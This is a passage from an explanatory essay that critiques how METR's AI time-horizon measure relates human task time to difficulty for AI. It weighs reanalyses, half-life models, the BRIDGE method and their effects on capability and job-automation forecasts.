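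The last two rows pull in opposite directions. Random errors make it likely that the tasks with the longest ratings are really shorter, since a task is more likely to end up at the top of the list if somebody overestimated it. Leaving out failed attempts, on the other hand, makes long tasks look too short. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and five timed tasks of eight hours or more are far too few to find out. ErnestScribbler also calculates that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. (How such errors affect forecasts is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

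Most of METR's alternative analyses give results within the published confidence intervals, but mainly because those intervals are so wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions about the analysis.

The 80% horizon provides little evidence independent of the 50% horizon. Both come from the same two-parameter curve, so a system that improves on very long tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon. In METR's comparison, the version that best predicted results on unseen tasks gives every AI system the same slope, and Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope did better than separate slopes. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system, so it adds no information about which system is more reliable.

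No task in version 1.1 takes people more than about 30 hours, and METR has warned since May 2026 that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite. In its November update, METR therefore added tasks that would take people far longer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

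## Whether tasks that take people longer are harder for models

METR's time horizons make sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems, and by the amount METR assumes. In its curve, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from 1 minute to 2 or from 8 hours to 16.

There is good reason to expect tasks that take people longer to be harder for models. Such tasks usually have more steps, and Kwa and colleagues observed that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills or knowledge each step requires. They also found that the time a task takes people strongly predicted whether agents succeeded. But METR's procedure would fit a straight line even if difficulty rose steeply with human time in one range and hardly at all in another.

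### Three steps and five questions

Nguyen and Fithian break capability anchoring into three steps:

1. Estimate the tasks' difficulties and the AI systems' abilities together from the results, for example with item response theory.
2. Find a function, f, that converts human time into difficulty.
3. Find the difficulty at which a system has an even chance of success, and convert it back into human time.

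If a system has an even chance of completing tasks of difficulty 7, which typically take people two hours, its horizon is two hours. METR in effect combines the first two steps and assumes in advance that f is a straight line.

The same steps would work with other units, such as the price a freelancer would charge for the task. Nguyen and Fithian give a checklist for deciding whether the result measures what we want it to:

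1. Do the tasks represent real ones, so that solving them shows the ability we care about?
2. Is one ability per system and one difficulty per task enough to predict the results, or would more numbers fit much better?
3. Does the unit mean the same thing for every task, and have researchers measured it well?
4. Does the unit predict how hard tasks are for AI systems? (They call this *predictiveness*.)
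5. Does the same step in the unit mean the same step in difficulty everywhere on the scale? (They call this *comparability*.)

Their analysis tests only predictiveness and comparability, and assumes favourable answers to the other three questions, which is a strong assumption. As noted above, METR has timed people on few long tasks, and contractors take much longer than maintainers. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, an hour of human time represents more work on a hard task than on an easy one. METR's published data aren't enough to check this, so ErnestScribbler has asked for more.

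### A spline in place of the straight line

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(t) in METR's equation with a function of it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t))

Here f is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined end to end. The data determine its shape, except that it cannot fall as human time rises. All 26 systems share the same f and slope β. METR had tried splines and found no improvement, probably because it fitted a separate spline to each system.

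A fuller version of the analysis lets two tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty:

task difficulty = f(log₂(t)) + family effect + task effect

The suite has 79 families, which are groups of similar tasks. The family effect makes all of a family's tasks harder or easier than their length suggests, and the task effect covers what is specific to one task.

The fuller version also accounts for how AI systems tend to repeat their successes and failures on a task. If attempts were independent and succeeded with the probability the straight line predicts, a system would get the same result on all its attempts at a task in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%, so ten attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

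Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation to compare the versions fairly. They split the families into five groups, fitted each version to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth, then repeated this until they had predicted the results in every group. Splitting by family matters because a near-copy of a task in the fitted data would make that task's results too easy to predict.

They scored the predictions in four ways. The Brier score is the squared error, so a prediction of 70% scores 0.09 if the system succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalizing each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and each success on a longer one. For the 80% horizon, the penalty for a failure on a shorter task is four times the penalty for a success on a longer one. They also weighted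 the tasks in three ways, which makes 12 measures.

Both spline versions beat the straight line on all 12. That straight line, an improved version with a shared slope, beat METR's original method on 11.

Much of the gain, though, comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For most individual systems, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the splines nearly coincide, so both give almost the same horizon for a recent system.

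### Ten times longer but hardly harder

The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its length, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, then, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch. One possible cause is the time people spend getting oriented, which was much of the time they spent on short tasks in METR's recordings. An AI system can read a page of instructions without much risk of failure, so getting oriented would add to the human time without making the task much harder for AI.

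On METR's plot, a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. The next table shows how different the two rises could be. In it, each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch and, for illustration, a tenth of a unit inside it. The slope β is 0.6, as for the invented system in the previous section.

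| | 3 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of human time | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Gain in ability needed, straight line | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Gain in ability needed, with the flat stretch | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| New success rate on tasks at the old horizon, with the flat stretch | 55% | 88% |

The system whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has barely improved on three-minute tasks, while the one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours has become fairly reliable at half-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian find this pattern in the real results, where a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar success rates at every task length.

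The flat stretch also makes horizons inside it hard to estimate precisely. With the numbers in the table, overestimating a system's ability by 0.33 units would lengthen its horizon by about 26% outside the flat stretch, but could multiply it by ten inside. For some of the GPT-4-era systems, the spline gives horizons outside METR's published 95% confidence intervals. Such intervals account for chance variation in the results, but not for the possibility that the straight line is the wrong shape.

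### How close the horizons are to a plain ability estimate

Despite the flat stretch, human time predicts difficulty for AI well across the whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian use as a reference a line on which human time would explain half of the variation in tasks' difficulty for AI, and they judge human time to be a strong predictor on METR's tasks. The relationship is much stronger than the agreement between people and models on most of the exams discussed earlier.

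They also found support for METR's plot, though not for labelling it in human time. Their analysis estimates each system's ability, α, without converting it into human time. When they stretched and shifted these estimates to match METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, the two agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would mean exact agreement). METR's horizons were closer to these ability estimates than to the improved horizons from the spline.

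Some of this agreement is automatic, because two analyses of the same results will put the systems in almost the same order even if one uses the wrong task difficulties. This happens for much the same reason that only total scores matter under the Rasch model. The spacing between the systems could still have differed, but it was nearly the same in both analyses.

The steady rise in METR's plot is a real rise in ability on these tasks, and one could interpret it without mentioning time. In a Rasch-type analysis, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. But the 0.996 does not support the label on the axis. Nguyen and Fithian point out that if f has a flat stretch, the plotted quantity isn't strictly a time horizon.

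The suite they analysed also stops at about 30 hours, and the line may not stay straight beyond that. They describe a hypothetical future with another flat stretch among tasks longer than a day, and warn that checks based on a linear analysis would miss it. METR (2026) reports that doubling the number of tasks of eight hours or more made the estimates for recent systems tighter. But adding long tasks makes the estimates more trustworthy only if someone also checks whether the line is still straight.

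### A constant half-life

Human time would be a natural unit if AI systems failed at a steady rate as they worked through a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes exactly this. In each minute of work, as measured by how long a person would take, a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

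p = (1/2)^(t / h)

Here h is the system's half-life, which is also its 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a system with a half-life of two hours completes 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks.

The formula explains why a system with a one-day horizon doesn't also have a two-day horizon, even when two days' work is just a day's work done twice. If the system has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

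It also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The horizon for success rate p, divided by the horizon for success rate q, is

ln(p) / ln(q)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

For the invented system with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, the two formulas compare as follows.

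| Human time | 8 minutes | 32 minutes | 128 minutes | 512 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve (β = 0.6) | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| Constant half-life | 96% | 84% | 50% | 6% |

The half-life curves and METR's curves differ most for long tasks. Ord drew half-life curves over METR's results for six AI systems and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's, better for some systems and worse for others. The half-life curve has the advantage of needing only one number per system, while METR's needs two. But Ord made no formal statistical comparison and calls the evidence only suggestive.

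If a model has a constant half-life, its 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. But the 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, and a constant half-life implies only 3.1 times. Success rates therefore seem to fall more gradually with task length than the formula predicts. Ord anticipates one reason, which is that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly than it would for any single rate of failure.

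Repeated attempts give more evidence against the idea of a steady risk. If a system had a 50% chance of completing a task because a fatal slip could happen in any minute, six attempts would all have the same result only once in 32 times. Yet GPT-5, as we saw, had the same result every time on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Its failures seem to depend mostly on the particular task. Different failure rates for different tasks could explain this, but the rates would have to differ so much that a task's length would be a poor guide to whether GPT-5 could do it.

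A half-life model also doesn't fit Nguyen and Fithian's finding that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard. A system with a half-life of 10 minutes should complete 87% of two-minute tasks but only 12.5% of half-hour tasks.

People's success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant half-life would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, so a constant half-life predicts that they would complete about 6% of those that take 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though the curve may also look this way because it combines people of different ability. If people do recover from mistakes more often, long tasks are a bigger obstacle for AI systems than for people.

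### Video, office work and other tasks

How long a task takes people isn't always a good guide to how hard it is for models. Ord mentions simple spatial reasoning, which people do quickly but AI systems sometimes can't do at all, and rote mathematics, which could take a person an extremely long time but a machine very little.

Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2025 METR study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, in which Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng found only a low correlation between how long people took on questions about videos and how well AI systems did on them. Kwa and Cheng concluded that the time horizon was not a sound measure for these questions.

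When a model's success hardly depends on how long a task takes people, the curve of success against human time is nearly flat, and the model's time horizon, the point where the curve crosses 50%, could be almost anywhere. Video questions may behave like this because a person has to watch the whole video, however easy the question is. By contrast, if AI systems are bad at operating a computer by looking at the screen, their horizon for such tasks may be very short, but it can still be meaningful as long as they do better on shorter tasks.

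Poor estimates of human time could also weaken the correlation. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) object in *BRIDGE* that METR's work across domains estimated human times with rules of thumb specific to each benchmark.

Evidence on ordinary work matters more for claims about jobs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a 2026 paper by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour market tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that it found the time a task takes people to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a weak basis for predicting which office tasks AI can do, even for tasks of the same length.

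A new domain can also show a weak correlation because its tasks vary less in length. Suppose human times in a suite as varied as METR's have a standard deviation of four doublings and correlate with difficulty at 0.9. In a suite with the same slope and scatter but a standard deviation of only one doubling, the correlation would be 0.46. Part of METR's strong correlation therefore comes from the wide range of its tasks, from very short to day-long, so researchers should compare slopes as well as correlations across domains.

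Even where the time people need for a task poorly predicts how hard it is for AI systems, tasks that are hard for one system may still be hard for others. Nguyen and Fithian note that a single scale of difficulty could remain useful in such a domain, but it would need a better unit than human time. They suggest robotics may be an example.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. By Naam's calculation, the METR-based 80% horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a reason not to apply METR's numbers directly to everyday research work, which is messier than a benchmark.

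The comparison is weaker evidence about whether human time predicts difficulty within that work. The METR side is extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the two sides may measure human time differently. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own employees would take, the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers could explain much of the gap. An 80% horizon is also sensitive to tasks that no system could complete. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, a system has to succeed on about 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's addendum responds to objections about the index and impossible tasks.

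### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR extended its measurements beyond the range that Nguyen and Fithian had examined. Kinniment and colleagues focus on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and include appendices on estimating difficulty and on time-horizon diagnostics. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks are longer and more open-ended.

The times that people would need for the longest tasks are again estimates. If these are no more accurate than METR's earlier expert estimates, a task that an expert puts at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Cotra had already said that the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 shouldn't be taken literally, partly because some human times were guesses.

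Faisal reports that the length of tasks AI systems can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. (According to both news reports, it doubled every four months on the original chart, but Ord notes that the first published estimate was seven months.) At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are also tenfold increases, and we have seen how different those two gains can be. Whether a rise from 40 hours to 400 is a large or small gain in ability depends on the shape of f for tasks that take weeks, and researchers have little evidence about that.

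The update also covered tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*, connects these results with how companies train AI systems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

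If this explanation is right, difficulty for AI depends on how quickly and clearly someone can check the work, as well as on how long the work takes. A person might need a week to write a program or a week to design a good evaluation, but the evaluation would be much harder for current AI systems. A single difficulty scale based on human time would therefore not work for both. However, the two judgment tasks are a small sample, and they don't show whether longer judgment tasks are harder than shorter ones. Testing this would require judgment tasks of many different lengths, each with a human completion time and an agreed pass mark.

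### Predicting human time from AI results

Because timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive, Liu and colleagues try to reduce the need for it. Their method, BRIDGE, reverses METR's approach by using how hard tasks are for AI systems to predict how long they would take people.

BRIDGE fits the two-parameter model from item response theory to AI systems' results on several benchmarks, including METR's original 170 tasks. This gives each task a difficulty, b, without using any human times. Liu and colleagues then fit a straight line to the METR tasks, whose human times, h, they know:

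log(h) = slope × b + intercept

The line has an R² of 0.81, so difficulty for AI accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. Once a new task's difficulty has been estimated from AI systems' results, the line gives its predicted human time.

They checked the predictions on two benchmarks for which some human times exist. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks people had sorted into four time ranges, the predicted times rose from each range to the next. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the first solvers' time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which estimated human times from the task descriptions, did worse on both benchmarks.

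The Cybench result is less impressive than it sounds. The R² was only 0.45, and Liu and colleagues left out every challenge that no model solved, because they can't estimate its difficulty reliably. Researchers most need BRIDGE for the longest tasks, which are the most expensive to time, but AI systems are also most likely to fail those tasks, so BRIDGE will often be least informative about them.

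Liu and colleagues also use BRIDGE to track progress. They find that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, close to the roughly seven months in METR's original paper, and they call this independent validation of METR's result. It is only partly independent, because they rely on METR's own tasks to convert ability into human time. Their argument for a straight line also can't confirm METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially, because it assumes that finding. They reason that if ability rises steadily over time, and so does the logarithm of the horizon, then the two must be proportional.

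BRIDGE does add an R² of 0.81 on METR's tasks between human times and difficulties that Liu and colleagues estimated without using those times. The two also matched well in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis. However, R² for the whole suite can be high even if difficulty doesn't rise with human time in the middle of the range, and a straight line would hide this.

When BRIDGE predicts a time of three hours for a task on a new benchmark, it means that the task is about as hard for AI systems as METR tasks that take people three hours. If the benchmark contained a spatial puzzle that people solve in one minute and most AI systems fail, BRIDGE would rate it as a long task, perhaps several hours, and the AI systems' results would not reveal the mistake. Liu and colleagues also found that success fell less steeply with predicted time on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations,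 than on METR's tasks. In ordinary professional work, a single difficulty scale therefore distinguishes less sharply than in software between tasks that AI systems can and can't do.

Researchers who want to use BRIDGE in a new field could time people on a modest random sample of that field's tasks, including some that AI systems fail, and check whether the line fitted to METR's tasks also fits these. This would take much less work than timing every task, and it would test an assumption that they would otherwise have to make without evidence.

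## What unequal item difficulty does to AI forecasts

Forecasters use test scores to make three kinds of prediction. A *trend forecast* compares AI systems only with one another, for example by predicting that time horizons will keep doubling every four months. A *human-level forecast* gives the date when AI systems will catch up with some group of people, such as the projected dates for passing the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's human tiers. A *job forecast* gives the date when an employer could hand the work over to AI.

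Trend forecasts depend least on how people perform. They require the items to keep the same relative difficulties from one generation of AI systems to the next, but it doesn't matter which items people find hard. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated AI systems' abilities without converting them into human time, the estimates rose almost exactly in step with METR's time horizons. The trend would therefore be real even if the conversion to human time were meaningless.

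Forecasting human-level performance also requires knowing where people fall on the scale, which brings back the problem of choosing anchor items. Forecasting AI's ability to do a job further requires knowing the score above which a system can do the work, and tests don't supply that score.

### Errors in level and errors in trend

Suppose METR's human times are all wrong by the same factor, c. Every horizon is then wrong by that factor too:

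log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + log₂(c)

METR's plot has a logarithmic axis, so this error moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. The doubling time stays correct. The date when the line reaches a given horizon moves by

doubling time × log₂(c)

A factor of 2.3, for example, is log₂(2.3) = 1.2 doublings. That moves the forecast date by 4.3 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, as in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, or by 8.4 months if they double every 7 months. The next table converts some gaps from earlier sections into months in the same way, assuming each gap is constant.

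| Possible error in the human scale | Factor | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out failed human attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 | 1 to 2 months | 2 to 4 months |
| Timing contractors instead of maintainers | 5 to 18 | 8 to 15 months | 16 to 29 months |
| Using METR-based horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google | 33 to 41 | 18 to 19 months | 35 to 38 months |

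Even very large errors in level move dates by only a year or two when progress is this fast.

An error that grows with task length is worse, because it also changes the doubling time. Suppose measured horizons rise from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 20 months, which is five doublings of four months each. Suppose also that METR timed more skilled people on the long tasks, and that they worked twice as fast as the people it timed on the short tasks would have. The short-task group would then need 16 hours for an "8-hour" task, so the true rise is six doublings and the true doubling time is 3.3 months. If the bias keeps growing at the same rate, the measured horizon will be too short by a factor of two after 20 months and four after 40.

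METR has corrected errors of this kind. METR (2026) reports that fixing the mistake in its fitting procedure cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. If the fix had lowered the newest horizon by 20% and left one from two years earlier unchanged, six doublings over those two years would have become 5.7, and the doubling time would have risen from 4 months to 4.2.

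The switch to version 1.1 of the task suite made a bigger difference. In the original suite, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for one version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, or 4.0 doublings. In version 1.1, it rose from 3.6 to 214 minutes, or 5.9 doublings. Because the release dates are the same, the doubling time between these two models falls by about a third. This comparison covers only two models, but METR does call the overall trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would also distort the trend, since a system can cross that stretch with little gain in ability.

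### The reanalysis of human times

METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. On 29 November 2026 ErnestScribbler published a test of how much errors in those times matter, which carried the uncertainty in them through to the horizons and doubling times.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. The first row of the table above and the factor of 2.3 both come from this analysis. The factor is hypothetical. The horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's people as a group were unusually fast or slow by as much as two people's times typically differ, but ErnestScribbler did not find that they were.

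Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, a small increase given that they were already very wide. The published interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range. If the 14% applies on the logarithmic scale, the range becomes about 18-fold.

A 10% error in the doubling time is harmless in a forecast one year ahead. Over ten doublings, it adds up to one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the current rate. The forecast is then off by a factor of 2, almost as much as the factor of 2.3 in level.

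ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, as in the example above. If it did, the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one, and AI progress is faster than the plot shows. The reanalysis also keeps METR's set of tasks, and the switch to version 1.1 suggests that the choice of tasks can affect the trend more than errors in the human times do. AI wrote practically all of the analysis code, but ErnestScribbler has published it, so others can check the results.

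### Where a model's curve crosses people's

A 50% horizon doesn't tell us how AI systems compare with people, because people also fail many long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different measure, the task length at which an AI system's success curve crosses that of METR's human test-takers. Below that length the AI system is more reliable, and above it people are. In the notation used earlier for METR's curves, with α′ and β′ for people, the crossing point is

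2^((α − α′) / (β − β′))

The post gives α = 4.1 and β = 0.58 for GPT-5, and α′ = 2.55 and β′ = 0.39 for METR's human test-takers. The 50% horizon is 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 98 minutes for the test-takers. But the test-takers' success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so GPT-5 is more reliable than they are on tasks shorter than 269 minutes (about four and a half hours) and less reliable on longer ones.

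Across models, the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. This is partly because the formula for the crossing point divides by a number that approaches zero as a model's slope β approaches the human slope. If GPT-5's slope fell from 0.58 to 0.50 and nothing else changed, its 50% horizon would roughly double, to about five hours, but its crossing point would become about 60 times as long, or 12 days of continuous work.

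Claude Opus 4.5 was an extreme case. Its slope of 0.40 was almost the same as the human slope, which put the crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking this number literally. The sensible reading is that Opus 4.5 was at least as reliable as METR's test-takers at every task length in the suite.

That conclusion depends on how hard the people tried. METR's human curve implies people would complete about 22% of 16-hour tasks, but METR has said its payment scheme gave them reasons to give up early. The post therefore also calculates the result if better-motivated people completed 50% of those tasks.

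| People's success on 16-hour tasks | Crossing point of Claude Opus 4.5 | Projected date when AI matches people at every length |
|---|---|---|
| 22%, from METR's curve | 444 billion minutes | About mid-2026 |
| 50%, assumed | 35.9 minutes | About the end of 2026 |

One assumption about motivation turns a system that matches people on every task into one that falls behind them after 36 minutes, yet it moves the projected date by only about six months. The date moves so little because the post extends the trend with a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date. Near that date, a huge change in height corresponds to a small change in time. With an ordinary exponential curve, AI systems would never match people at every task length. According to the post, the statistical case for the hyperbola is sensitive to which models are included.

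Unlike a horizon, the crossing point doesn't require tasks to be hard for people and AI systems for the same reasons, because it compares their success rates on the same tasks. If the human test-takers had good incentives, it would be sound evidence that a system beats those people on those tasks. But it can't show when a job will be automated. According to METR's existing human data, Opus 4.5 had caught up with people by the end of 2025, yet a year later none of the six models that Epoch AI tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

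### Order without distance

Even a perfectly measured trend may not show how much better AI systems are getting. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every current scale of AI capability can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. Similarly, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but we can't say that the first is 50% better, or that the gap between them is as large as the gap between two people who scored 7 and 9.

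Lewis applies this to horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability (426 minutes' worth) than all earlier AI research combined. Hardly anyone believes that, so we need to transform the horizon to get capability, and the data don't determine which transformation is right.

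A logarithm is the obvious candidate. METR gives every model the same tasks, and Lewis points out that the horizon doubles with about every six additional percentage points of tasks solved. A plot of the percentage of tasks solved therefore looks much like METR's plot of horizons on a logarithmic axis. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a steady rise in ability would look exponential when measured in human time. Exponential growth in horizons and a steady rise in Epoch AI's index would then describe the same progress.

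The distances between models on Epoch AI's index also depend on assumptions. Lewis replaced each model's index value with its rank and found that the ranks and values had a correlation of about 0.97, so the plot would look similar even if the distances carried no information. Lewis also doubts the apparent speed-up of 2024, which appears in both the index and the horizons. Around that time, models on both measures were moving from older, simpler items to harder ones that may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If the harder items do, the same gain in ability would raise scores more, so part of the speed-up comes from the tests, and its appearance in both measures isn't independent confirmation.

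The best reply is that a date forecast doesn't need distances. If horizons reach one work week in a certain month, they do so whether we plot hours, the logarithm of hours or the percentage of tasks solved. The scale matters only when we decide what it means for a trend to continue. If horizons have been 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours at equal intervals, a straight line on a logarithmic axis predicts 16 hours next, while adding the latest gain of 4 hours again predicts 12. We can learn from experience which rule works better, and the logarithmic one has a good record. In METR's original data, horizons grew smoothly from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* adds that the trend doesn't depend on METR's choice of success curve, since many other curves also produce exponential growth.

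In this form the reply protects short forecasts better than long ones.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's version 1.1 results. The curves fit past results about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The reply also doesn't justify statements such as "this model is twice as capable", which do need distances.

### Cotra's forecast in horizon units

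Cotra's forecast for 2026, described in the first section, is a trend forecast. For horizons to grow from about 5 hours in January to 24 by the end of the year, they must double 2.3 times, or once every five months. After METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That takes another 3.1 doublings in ten months, or one every 3.3 months.

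A constant error in the human times hardly affects a forecast like this. If METR's hours are all too long by a factor of two, the starting value, the prediction and the result are all doubled, and the errors cancel. A change of tasks is more serious, because the result is then measured on a different scale from the prediction. The figure of about 40 hours that Faisal reported in November is 1.3 doublings short of 100 hours, but the interval for Opus 4.6 alone spanned 3.6 doublings, so it is too early to say that the revision went too far.

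Cotra also had evidence besides the 12-hour estimate. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. These human times are rough, but the conclusion that agents would soon succeed more than half the time on day-long tasks would hold even if those times were far off.

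Cotra also doubts that horizons will keep their meaning at this length. A year-long project is usually a collection of smaller tasks that a team can divide, whereas several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test. If an AI system could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of such systems might make progress on projects of any size. The measured horizon could then jump from weeks to years with little gain in ability, as in another flat stretch. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has instead proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need.

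### From horizons to jobs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to use horizons to forecast when AI could do a job. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting this milestone, despite its flaws. Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

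Two of the reasons for the change illustrate the difference between trend and level. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because version 1.1 of METR's suite showed a faster trend, and cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was impressive. We can calculate the effect of each cut, starting from an 80% horizon of one hour and counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

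| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 60 months | 44 months |

The faster trend makes the forecast date 16 to 19 months earlier, and the lower requirement makes it 6 to 9 months earlier. The group's actual model gives earlier dates because it allows growth to speed up. The doubling time is estimated from data, although it changed partly because the tasks changed. The one-year requirement is a judgment that testing on METR's suite cannot confirm or refute.

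By August the group was more openly doubtful about this step. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They add that people strongly disagree about how much horizon growth will speed up, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

Naam finds a growing gap between METR-based horizons and the far shorter horizons OpenAI reports for its own internal work, which is a further problem for job forecasts. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's plot predict. If that continues, the shift of about 18 months in the earlier table is too small, and the doubling time on METR's tasks is wrong for OpenAI's work. But four months is a short period from which to infer a trend.

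The August update introduced two other ways to set the threshold. One is AI companies' revenue, and Lewis, too, suggests that money may be the least bad measure of capability. The other is *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. For uplift, the group finds how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extends that trend. An uplift of 1.2 would become 1.4 after one doubling, 1.8 after two and 2.6 after three. The uplift method uses no test items, so unequal item difficulty can't distort it, but it requires companies to know how much faster their engineers have become.

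### The November forecast

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

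Their main evidence was METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of AI progress, rather than a horizon. METR had put that rate at about twice the company's historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would have been unsurprising, and had attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

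| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much uplift each point on Epoch AI's index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a factor of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

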